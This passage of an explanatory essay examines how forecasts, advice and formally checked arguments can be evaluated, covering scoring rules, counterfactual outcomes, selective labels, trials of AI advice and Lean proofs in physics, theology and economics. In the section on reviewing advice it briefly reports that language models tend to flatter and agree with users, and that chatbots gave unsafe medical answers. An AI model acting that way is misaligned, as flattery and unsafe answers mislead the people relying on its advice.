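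| A, and B, which must happen if A does | B is at least as likely as A | Snow in Leeds 30%, snow in England 20% |
| A, B, "A and B", "A or B" | The first two add up to the same as the last two | 50%, 40%, 30% and 80% |

When a set of forecasts breaks a rule, another set would score better whatever happens. In the first row, the two Brier scores add up to 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it doesn't (lower is better). Changing the forecasts to 55% and 45% reduces those totals to 0.405 and 0.605.

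These checks resemble a proof kernel's, because a program can instantly apply a few exact rules to any forecast, even one about the year 2100. But they don't test whether a forecast matches what happens. Someone who gives a 99% chance that Leeds will be under the sea by Friday, and a 1% chance that it won't, passes the first check because the two probabilities add up to 100%.

### Rare, distant and self-affecting events

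Forecasting records for rare events are seldom long enough to tell two forecasters apart. If a kind of disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 2% while another says 1%, the formula gives 3,136 as the number of independent questions needed. At one question a year, that would take over three thousand years.

An average Brier score also gives rare events little weight. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% chance and 50 with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the other questions scores 0.125. A second forecaster, who knows nothing special about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the other questions, gets a better score of about 0.1, even though the first would be more useful to someone preparing for earthquakes.

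Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 until 2100, so people look at the forecaster's record on shorter-term questions. The questions in FutureEval's spring season, for example, were all about events between January and May 2026. But skill at predicting next month's petrol price may not carry over to forecasts a century ahead, and testing whether it does would take a century.

Some forecasts change the probability of the event they predict. Suppose a famous forecaster publishes a probability p that a bank will fail this month. Frightened customers then withdraw their money, which makes the real chance of failure 0.1 + 0.8p.

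| Published forecast | Real chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the 50% forecast matches the real chance, and it has the worst expected score. The proof that the Brier score is proper assumed that q doesn't depend on the forecast, but here it does. A forecaster who cared only about the score could say the bank was certain to fail and be right nine times out of ten.

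A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a flood will kill people in a valley, and everyone leaves, the flood kills nobody and the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.81. The forecast may still have been excellent about what would have happened if they had stayed, but a record of outcomes can't show that.

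## Why does the outcome of advice not show whether the advice was good?

If everyone leaves the valley before a flood, nobody finds out what would have happened had they stayed. All advice has this problem. A friend who tells someone to take a job in Leeds is claiming that moving will turn out better than staying, but the person can only do one. If they move and are miserable, the advice may still have been right, because their old employer might have gone bankrupt a month later.

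### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes, which are the results that would follow from each available choice. For a patient, let Y₁ be the outcome with a treatment and Y₀ the outcome without it. The effect of the treatment on that patient is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986).

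The textbook chapter *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, who would live another four years with the standard treatment but only one with a new operation. If she has the standard treatment, her doctors see her live the four years. The one year is a counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened under a different choice. Her doctors gave her the better treatment, but her medical record doesn't show that it was better.

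### Two worlds with the same data

Even a very large experiment wouldn't solve the problem. The blog post *A counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference* (2021) sorts patients into four types, which help to show why. Here are two imaginary worlds with 100 patients each.

| Type of patient | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without treatment | 50 | 0 |
| Doesn't recover either way | 50 | 0 |
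| Recovers only with treatment | 0 | 50 |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0 | 50 |

In World A the treatment affects nobody. In World B it saves half of the patients and harms the other half. Suppose researchers in each world run a perfect randomised trial, in which a coin toss decides who gets the treatment. In both worlds, half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated ones. Even a trial with a million patients would give the same figures, so the researchers can't tell which world they are in.

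*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) uses almost the same example, with website users in place of patients, and derives the exact range for the share of people harmed that is consistent with the data. If p₁ is the share of patients who recover with treatment and p₀ is the share who recover without it, the share harmed is at least p₀ − p₁ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. The upper limit holds because anyone the treatment harms would recover without it but not with it. If a treatment raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60%, it could be harming anywhere from none to 40% of patients.

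Knowing more about the patients narrows the range. Suppose the recovery rate is 90% among younger patients and 10% among older ones, with or without treatment. Then the treatment can harm at most 10% of each group. But Kallus proves that the range shrinks to a single number only when, within each group of similar patients, everyone has the same outcome with the treatment or everyone has the same outcome without it.

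Judea Pearl's group argues on its blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, that records of what people do outside a trial can add to what the trial shows. Suppose that in ordinary life half of the patients choose the treatment, half refuse it, and all of them recover. In the trial, only half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. The people who would have chosen the treatment all recover with it, which accounts for every recovery in the treated group, so the treatment must fail everyone who would have refused it. By the same reasoning, those who would have chosen it never recover without it. This is World B, and the patients somehow know which type they are.

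*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) calls it "dangerously misguided" to base treatment on individual effects that nobody can observe. It defends standard decision theory, in which a doctor compares recovery rates for patients with similar measured characteristics. This seems right for a doctor who has only the trial results. In both worlds, a new patient has a 50% chance of recovery with or without treatment, so knowing which world they were in wouldn't change the doctor's choice. Researchers would still want to know, because a test that identified the two types could save everyone in World B, while no such test exists in World A.

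### What a randomised trial can check

Nobody can observe Y₁ − Y₀ for one patient, but its average over a population equals the average of Y₁ minus the average of Y₀. Researchers can estimate these two averages from different people, and Holland calls this the statistical solution.

Advice, like forecasts, can be checked over many cases together. Researchers can check an advising policy, which is a rule for what to recommend to whom, even though they can't check whether moving to Leeds was right for one person. They randomly choose who gets the policy's advice, then compare the average outcomes of people who got it and people who didn't.

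### Judging a new policy from old decisions

A trial takes time, and a bad policy could hurt people during it. Researchers therefore often try to judge a new policy from records of an old one, which they call off-policy evaluation. The usual formula is

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

In case i of n past cases, xᵢ is what the adviser knew, aᵢ is the recommendation and rᵢ is the result. π₀ is the probability that the old policy would make this recommendation, and π is the probability that the new one would. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call the method inverse propensity score weighting. It gives more weight to cases where the new policy would be more likely than the old one to make the same recommendation.

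Suppose a careers office randomly recommended a course to each of 100 people, with an 80% chance of coding and a 20% chance of nursing. A new policy would recommend each course half the time.

| Course | People | Found work | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 40 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 |
| Nursing | 20 | 14 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |

The estimate is (40 × 0.625 + 14 × 2.5) / 100, or 60%, compared with 54% under the old policy. If the office had recommended nursing to only one person in 100, that person would have had a weight of 50, and the estimate would have depended heavily on their luck.

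The method fails if the old policy never tried something the new one recommends. Suppose another policy would recommend nursing half the time and plumbing the other half, but the office had never recommended plumbing. Only the nursing students would count toward the estimate, which would be 14 × 2.5 / 100, or 35%. The true figure could be anywhere from 35%, if plumbing courses never lead to work, to 85%, if they always do. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the estimate leaves out exactly the expected reward from the untried choices, and more data from the old policy doesn't help.

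The error can also make a bad policy look good. If the office had scored each person 0 for finding work and −1 for not finding it, every plumbing recommendation would count as 0, the best possible score. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example on this scale where the formula can rate a policy with a true average of −0.7 above one with a true average of −0.1, because the worse policy makes untried choices at least 60% of the time.

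Researchers tested three remedies: forbidding untried choices, estimating their results from similar choices, and limiting how often the new policy can make them. The third worked particularly well. But a policy that stays close to past decisions can't offer much original advice. When an adviser recommends something new, the records can't show whether the adviser is brilliant or reckless.

### The loan nobody made

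Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from recording the outcome that matters. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a company that D'Amour helped as a student. The company made very small loans and wanted to know whether an AI system could choose borrowers better than its loan officers. When the officers had approved a loan that the system would have refused, the records showed whether the borrower repaid. But when the officers had refused a loan that the system would have approved, the company couldn't tell whether the borrower would have repaid, because it never made the loan.

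Suppose loan officers approved 60 of 100 applications. An AI system would have approved 50 of those 60, of which 45 were repaid, and another 20 that the officers refused. Because those 20 applicants never received loans, we don't know how many would have defaulted. The system's default rate could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 25 of its 70 borrowers, or 7% to 36%.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Assuming that the 20 would have behaved like approved borrowers with similar records may not solve it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the person deciding may have seen something nobody recorded. If an officer visited an applicant's shop and found the shelves empty, approved borrowers with the same paperwork were probably a better risk than that applicant.

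A trial can avoid part of the problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge could release people without a deposit or demand cash bail. The judge could make two kinds of mistake. The records show when someone released without a deposit then committed a crime or missed a court date, but not when someone made to post cash bail would have done neither without it.

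In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation from a risk score based on age and criminal history. The share of people who would behave well if released without bail is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. So if 70% of one group are released without bail and behave well, and 72% of the other, unnecessary bail must be two percentage points less common in the second group. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing how much unnecessary bail there was in either group.

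In interim data from 1,891 cases, seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but still disagreed in about a quarter of cases. Following the score alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it would have required unnecessary bail. Following a large language model would also have led to worse decisions.

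### Why people judge by results anyway

In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rate the same decision more highly if it turns out well, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. Their first experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. He or his doctor decided to go ahead. Some participants then read that the operation succeeded, and others that it failed.

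| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Participants rated decisions on a scale from −3 (an inexcusable mistake) to 3 (a clearly correct decision). Even those who said the outcome shouldn't count gave lower ratings after a failure.

An outcome can be weak evidence of an adviser's skill if you don't already know how skilled they are. Suppose a good adviser's clients succeed 70% of the time and a poor adviser's 50%, and you think yours is equally likely to be either. One success raises the chance that your adviser is good from 50% to 58%. But participants in the experiment already knew the risks of the operation, so the result gave them almost no reason to judge the decision differently.

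### Trials of AI advice

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the largest recent trial, which studied breast cancer screening in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

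| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row shows the trial's main measure. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the result met that standard. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

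Screening is easier to check than lending because many missed cancers show up later, whereas nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. But we can't tell from the trial which women AI helped, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding one of those doesn't help the woman.

Personal advice is harder to measure. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK had a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

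People who followed the advice reported a bigger improvement in well-being than people who didn't. This difference doesn't show that the advice worked, because followers in the hobby group, which served as the control, improved at least as much. Overall, the two groups ended up with about the same well-being. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The study doesn't rule out slower benefits, and good career advice might take years to help.

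### When the model does well and its users don't

A language model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its advice will help. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Users often left out details the model needed, or didn't pick the right suggestion from its reply.

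Doctors can have similar trouble. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. These models are now old, but a better model doesn't by itself make people describe their symptoms more fully or give up a wrong diagnosis.

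The same thing happens with tasks that take seconds. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. People with AI help never became more accurate than the AI itself. They would have done at least as well by always copying its answer, though they would then have copied its mistakes too. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, bad advice made pharmacists less accurate at checking medicines when the AI did not show how sure it was. Showing its uncertainty protected them against bad advice to approve the wrong medicine. Only 30 pharmacists completed the experiment, so the result needs repeating.

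Averages can also hide how often advice changes decisions. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* compared the radiation doses that 17 evaluators chose with and without AI help for cancer patients. Most tests found no significant overall shift in the doses, but the evaluators had changed 75 of 144 decisions. The study could detect these changes because it recorded both decisions for each patient. A patient can receive only one of the two doses, so no study could record both outcomes.

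### When people can replay the alternative

Holland describes another way around the fundamental problem, which he calls the scientific solution. If a light comes on when someone flicks the switch, we conclude that flicking the switch turned it on. This assumes the light would otherwise have stayed off, which is reasonable unless it has been flickering. Some advice can be checked this way, because people can return to the same starting point and try the other choice.

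- In chess, a player can set up the position again and try the move they rejected. A computer can play thousands of games from each of the two positions. The answer still depends on who is playing, since the best move for a computer may lead to a position that a beginner can't handle.
- In software, a programmer can run two versions of a program on copies of the same data and compare the results. This doesn't show how customers would have reacted to the version they never saw.
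- In logistics, a delivery company can use yesterday's orders and traffic records to estimate how long another route would have taken, because one van hardly affects the traffic.

Even then, the records may lack the number needed. If a bakery makes 100 loaves and sells 80, the owner knows that 90 would have been enough. But if it sells all 100 by noon, the owner doesn't know how many more customers would have bought one, just as a bank doesn't know whether a borrower it refused would have repaid.

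Researchers sometimes simulate the alternative instead. Stanford GSB describes a study that estimated how people would fare if they followed AI financial advice over a lifetime. Many of the simulated users retired with more than $1 million, while about 40% of the real people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000 in savings. Comparing these figures isn't a fair test of the advice, because real people lose interest, face emergencies and ignore good suggestions. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that the advice moved people closer to what standard economic models recommend, but adjusted spending poorly after a change in income. If those models are wrong about what makes a good retirement, the wrong advice will score well in the simulation.

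### Checking the reasoning instead

Aiyer and colleagues write that an unbiased judge would use only the information available at the time of the decision. This suggests checking the reasoning behind advice and ignoring its result. For the heart patient, a reviewer could compare ten more years of life without the operation to an average of 13.8 years with it (a 92% chance of about 15 years, assuming the life expectancy of 70 applies to people who survive the operation). The operation would also relieve his pain. The advice to operate was therefore reasonable, even if he dies in surgery.

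Before anyone acts on advice, this kind of review can catch false statements, bad arithmetic, ignored risks and conclusions that don't follow. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors examined 888 answers that four chatbots gave to questions patients might ask. They found problems in 21.6% of the best chatbot's answers and 43.2% of the worst chatbot's.

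The reviewer has to know the subject, and the person receiving the advice often doesn't. Users' approval is a poor substitute for expert review because models tend to flatter people and agree with them. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, an exploratory analysis linked flattery to people being more likely to follow the advice. A team at Stanford University (2026) found that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

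Expert reviewers can also miss a fact that isn't in the conversation, such as a second illness that raises the risk of the operation far above 8%. They may also agree on a wrong principle. For centuries doctors recommended bleeding for many diseases, and a careful reviewer who shared their theory would have approved. Only a comparison with patients who weren't bled could have exposed the mistake.

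Reviewers may also approve advice that is harmless but doesn't help. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular replies on Reddit, including on how effective they expected it to be. Luettgau and colleagues found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages, and they blocked those messages before anyone saw them. A reviewer who read the rest would have found little to object to, and would not have known that talking about hobbies helped people just as much.

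## What does formally checking the mathematics in a scientific or policy argument establish?

Reviewing the reasoning behind advice means judging whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether the premises are true. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All fish can fly, and a trout is a fish, so a trout can fly" is valid but not sound.

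A proof kernel can confirm that a scientific or policy argument is valid, meaning that if its premises hold, so does its conclusion. Someone still has to find out whether the premises hold.

### When is 200 in thirty years worth 100 now?

Suppose a government can spend 100 on a flood wall today and avoid 200 of damage in thirty years. Economists usually compare the two amounts by choosing a yearly discount rate r and dividing the later amount by 1 + r for every year of waiting. The net present value of the wall is then

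NPV = −100 + 200 / (1 + r)³⁰

This is positive exactly when (1 + r)³⁰ is less than 2, which means that r is below 2^(1/30) − 1, or about 2.34%.

| Discount rate | Net present value |
|---|---|
| 1.4% | 31.8 |
| 2.34% | about 0 |
| 4% | −38.3 |

An author who tried to prove this in Lean for every number r would fail. At r = −1 the formula divides by zero, and Lean defines the result as 0. The net present value is then −100, even though −1 is below the threshold. The author can prove the theorem after adding the premise that r is greater than −1. Nobody would use a discount rate of −100%, but in other arguments a missing premise may matter a great deal.

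Lean requires a proof to state only the premises that the mathematics needs. The formula also assumes that the wall will work, but Lean accepts the proof even if this assumption is never stated. If the wall has only an 80% chance of working, the expected saving is 160 and the threshold falls to about 1.58%. Both theorems are correct, and an engineer has to decide which one describes the wall.

The proof also leaves open which rate to use. In his 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, Nicholas Stern used about 1.4%, while William Nordhaus argued for rates of around 4% or more. They were on opposite sides of the threshold for a project like this one. Stern's figure came from a standard formula:

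r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is the rate at which people's welfare is discounted merely because they live later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Stern used 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%. A proof assistant could check the formula's derivation from assumptions about welfare. But Stern thought it wrong to give future people less weight, while Nordhaus wanted a rate consistent with what investors actually earn, and no derivation can resolve that disagreement.

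### An error in a physics paper

Formalising an argument can also show that it isn't valid. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) reports an error in a widely cited 2006 paper, *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* by Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues. He had picked the paper because he expected it to be correct and easy to formalise.

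The standard theory of particle physics has one Higgs doublet, a kind of field, and the paper studies an extension with two. The model's potential gives an energy for every state of the fields. It is stable if there is some number that the energy never goes below. Let K be the overall size of the fields, and let k stand for three numbers, k₁, k₂ and k₃, that describe how the two fields compare. The squares of these three numbers add up to at most 1. The energy is

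K · J₂(k) + K² · J₄(k)

where J₂ and J₄ depend on the model's constants. The 2006 paper claimed that the potential is stable exactly when, for every k, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative.

This condition guarantees a lowest energy for each k separately. When J₄ is positive and J₂ is negative, that lowest energy is −J₂²/(4J₄). But the lowest energies for different k might have no common lower bound. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². In the table, k₂ has the most negative value allowed for each k₁.

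| k₁ | k₂ | J₄ | Lowest energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.436 | 0.01 | −4.75 |
| 0.99 | −0.141 | 0.0001 | −49.75 |
| 0.999 | −0.045 | 0.000001 | −499.75 |

At k₁ = 1, J₄ is zero, but k₂ must then be zero too, so the paper's condition holds everywhere. The energy still has no lower limit. The mistake was to treat "each k has its own lower limit" as if it meant "one lower limit works for every k".

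Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error that anyone has found in a physics paper through formalisation. The paper was one of the first research papers in physics that anyone had tried to formalise, so he worries about errors in others, though one paper is a very small sample. He doesn't expect the error to affect much later work, because it concerns only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable. Maniatis and colleagues have since revised their paper to add the missing condition, that J₂² is at most some fixed multiple of J₄ wherever J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, and to thank him.

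The corrected theorem is about the model. The model has five Higgs particles, and physicists have so far found one, so experiments still have to show whether the model describes nature.

### "But BET isn't accurate"

*Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues, 2022) formalises two theories of how gas molecules stick to a surface. Irving Langmuir's theory allows a single layer of molecules, which covers a share Kp/(1 + Kp) of the surface, where p is the gas pressure and K is a constant. The usual derivation divides by several quantities without stating that they are nonzero, and the Lean proof needed these conditions as extra premises.

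BET theory, which Stephen Brunauer, Paul Emmett and Edward Teller published in 1938, allows any number of layers. It predicts a volume of gas on the surface proportional to

Cx / ((1 − x)(1 − x + Cx))

where x is proportional to the pressure and C is a constant. The volume becomes infinite at x = 1, and the 1938 paper identified this with the pressure at which the gas condenses, since the volume should become infinite there too. Bobbin and colleagues note that this reasoning works only if C is at least 1. If C is 0.5, for example, the formula also becomes infinite at x = 2, so two different pressures fit the description. They couldn't prove the step in Lean, so they made it a premise, which any reader of the theorem can now see.

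Bobbin and colleagues claim to have proved only that the equations of BET theory follow from its assumptions. They accept that these assumptions often don't fit real surfaces, which is why an experimentalist replied "but BET isn't accurate" when one of them described the proof.

Their manuscript also had a typo in one of the Langmuir equations, which they and the reviewers missed and a reader of the online preprint later found. They remark that Lean catches such typos immediately. That is true of typos in Lean code, but this one was in the printed text, which the kernel does not check.

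### How Gödel's premises proved too much

Premises that each look reasonable can still contradict each other. In a manuscript from 1970, Kurt Gödel argued that a God-like being necessarily exists, meaning a being with every "positive" property. He didn't define "positive", but he gave axioms for it, including these three:

- Of any property and its opposite, exactly one is positive.
- If a positive property entails another property, that one is positive too. (One property entails another if it is impossible to have the first without the second.)
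- Necessary existence is positive.

Gödel defined an essence of a thing as a property that entails all of that thing's properties. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has it. In *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019) trace a contradiction in his argument to his definition of essence, which doesn't require a thing to have its own essence.

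1. Nothing can be different from itself. The property of being different from itself therefore entails every property, because nothing could ever have it and lack another.
2. So this impossible property counts as an essence of everything.
3. Nothing can have it, so nothing can have necessary existence.
4. Necessary existence is then also an impossible property, so it entails every property.
5. But necessary existence is positive, so every property is positive, along with its opposite. This contradicts the first axiom.

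Philosophers had known Gödel's ontological argument since the early 1970s, but Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that nobody noticed the contradiction in its axioms until an automated prover called Leo-II found it in 2013. Because the axioms are inconsistent, they prove both that God exists and that God doesn't. Dana Scott's version of the argument adds the requirement that a thing must have a property for that property to be its essence, which blocks the derivation of the contradiction.

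The same thing can happen in a policy argument. If a plan assumes that total spending will be at most 100, with at least 60 for health and at least 50 for schools, the minimums add up to 110, and someone could use the contradiction to "prove" that any policy is affordable. A prover can search for contradictions, but a failed search doesn't show that the premises are consistent. It is better to find a model, an example in which all the premises are true together. For the flood wall, setting r = 1% gives such a model. A model also lets people see what they are agreeing to. Scott's axioms have models, but Kirchner and colleagues point out that each contains only one possible world, so nothing in it could have been otherwise.

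### Listing the premises behind each conclusion

Philosophers call this consequence modal collapse, meaning that whatever is true is necessarily true. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) describes it as the best-known objection to Gödel's argument, though the philosopher Srećko Kovač has argued that Gödel intended the collapse.

In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) shows which premises lead to it. Working with Anthropic's Claude, he moved 30 files of definitions and proofs from Isabelle to Lean, then ran `#print axioms` on every theorem. Scott's version has the three axioms above and two more: being God-like is positive, and positive properties are necessarily positive.

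| Result in Scott's version | Premises the proof uses |
|---|---|
| There is at most one God-like being | The first axiom |
| Something could have any given positive property | The first two axioms |
| A God-like being necessarily exists | All five, and symmetry |
| Modal collapse | All five, and symmetry |

Symmetry is the assumption that if one world is possible from the standpoint of another, the reverse is also true. The last two results rest on the same assumptions, so anyone who accepts Scott's premises to prove that God exists must also accept modal collapse. Anthony Anderson avoided the collapse by changing two definitions and keeping only half of the first axiom, the half under which a positive property's opposite is not positive. Kirchner and colleagues note that his version allows more than one God-like being.

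These lists can still include assumptions that a theorem doesn't need. Benzmüller's first proof of the contradiction in Gödel's axioms used the assumption that at least one individual exists, but only because an automatic tactic happened to use it.

### Voting, tax and patents

Economists have proved some famous conditionals of this kind. Kenneth Arrow's theorem is about rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

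- If every voter prefers Ann to Bob, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of Ann and Bob depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter always decides the result.

Tobias Nipkow checked two proofs of Arrow's impossibility theorem in Isabelle in 2009, but people who design elections still have to choose which of the theorem's conditions to give up.

Law is harder, because the premises include both what the statute means and what happened. Denis Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala, a programming language for writing tax and benefit rules next to the legal text they come from. When they wrote out the French rules on family benefits in Catala, they found a bug in the government's software. They also proved the core steps of Catala's compiler correct. That proof covers the translation from Catala into a working program, but lawyers still have to confirm that the Catala version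 matches the law.

Patent cases depend more heavily on facts. A patent claim lists the parts of an invention, and a product normally infringes only if it has all of them. In *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, Koomullil (2026) uses machine learning to score how well each part of a claim matches a product's documentation. A program then uses the scores to calculate how much of the claim the product covers, and Lean checks a proof that the calculation is correct.

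Suppose a patent claim has three independent parts of equal weight, and the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The coverage is 80%. If the product actually lacks the third part, the last score should have been 0. The coverage would then be 57%, and the product wouldn't normally infringe. Lean would still accept 80%, because that is the correct average of the scores it received. Koomullil compares the system to a formally verified calculator, whose user is responsible for entering the right numbers. He tested the system on an invented memory module, so nobody yet knows how often its conclusions would agree with a court's.

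### Sorting the errors in a debt study

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced countries with public debt above 90% of GDP had average growth of −0.1% a year between 1946 and 2009. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the paper in support of austerity, according to LSE's *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity*, an article by one of the paper's critics. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, repeatedly failed to reproduce the results. He found out why after the two economists sent him their spreadsheets, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013).

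Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth*, put the average at 2.2%. They had three main objections.

| Objection | Would a formal check catch it? |
|---|---|
| The spreadsheet averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark | Yes, if the specification requires every country |
| The study left out some early postwar data for Australia, Canada and New Zealand | No |
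| Each country counted equally, however many years it had spent above 90% | No |

Nobody defends the first error, a mistake in the spreadsheet range. Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) corrected it in *Errata* and thanked their critics. A formal check would have caught it only if someone had separately written down which countries belonged in the average. If whoever wrote the specification had copied the range from the spreadsheet, the check would have passed despite the error.

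The other two, leaving out data and weighting countries equally, are choices. Reinhart and Rogoff said they left out the data because they had only just received it when they published and hadn't had time to clean it up, an explanation The Daily Beast's *Rogoff and Reinhart Respond* found convincing. The weighting matters because Britain had 19 years above 90%, with average growth of 2.4%, while New Zealand had one such year in the study, with growth of −7.6%. Counting the two countries equally gives an average of −2.6%, but counting every year equally gives 1.9%. The first method gives New Zealand's one year as much weight as Britain's 19, while the second lets Britain dominate the average. In *Responding to Our Critics*, Reinhart and Rogoff rejected the charge that their weighting was unconventional. A proof assistant would accept either average, as long as the definition matched the calculation.

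Correcting the slip alone raised the average from −0.1% to 0.2%, closing 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points between the two sides' estimates. A formal check would therefore have left most of the gap. It also couldn't have shown whether high debt slows growth or slow growth leads to high debt.

### When people hear "verified" as "true"

The first computer checks of Gödel's argument for God's existence, in 2013, confirmed that its conclusion follows from Scott's axioms. Few people who doubt God's existence would accept those axioms. The news spread in a simplified form, and Gerard links in *On the Computational Proof for God's Existence* to an ABC News story with "computer-scientists-prove-god-exists" in its address. Benzmüller writes in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument* that theologians and philosophers still need to investigate the new variants that computers have helped to find.

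This borrowed authority is a bigger risk in policy, where readers may have no opinion about the premises and trust the word "verified" instead. The simplest remedy is to put the main premise in the same sentence as the result, as in "the wall is worth building if the discount rate is below 2.34%", rather than "a formally verified analysis supports the wall". A table in Koomullil's paper shows that Lean has checked the coverage calculation, but that most of the theorems about the system's other uses have only an informal argument. Someone who reads only the title, which begins "Formally Verified Patent Analysis", would not learn this.

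### Does the disagreement get smaller?

Supporters of formal checking can point out that people stop arguing about whatever the check settles. The physicists' disagreement was purely mathematical, and it ended with a corrected paper. The debt dispute narrowed similarly once Herndon had the spreadsheets. In a reply reproduced in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, the two economists admitted the slip but denied that it changed their central message. After that, the argument was about the data, the weights and what the averages meant.

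A proved threshold can also show that a disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Two officials may prefer discount rates of 1.4% and 2%, but both rates are below 2.34%, so both officials should support the flood wall if they accept the other premises.

One objection to formal checking is that people often disagree only about the premises. Stern and Nordhaus could both do the arithmetic, so they would have learned nothing new from a formal proof of it. Checking is most useful when the mathematics is long enough for a mistake to go unnoticed, as in the Higgs paper, and least useful when the argument is short and the disagreement is about ethics.

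Formal wording can even make a premise harder to find. Suppose an author defines "worthwhile" in Lean as "having a positive net present value at a discount rate of 1.4%", then proves that the flood wall is worthwhile. The command `#print axioms` would list at most Lean's three standard axioms, because the rate is part of a definition and the command lists only axioms. Benzmüller's audit could show the disputed premises because he had declared them as axioms. An opponent of the wall would have to read the definition of "worthwhile" to find the 1.4%, and most people with a view on flood defences can't read Lean.
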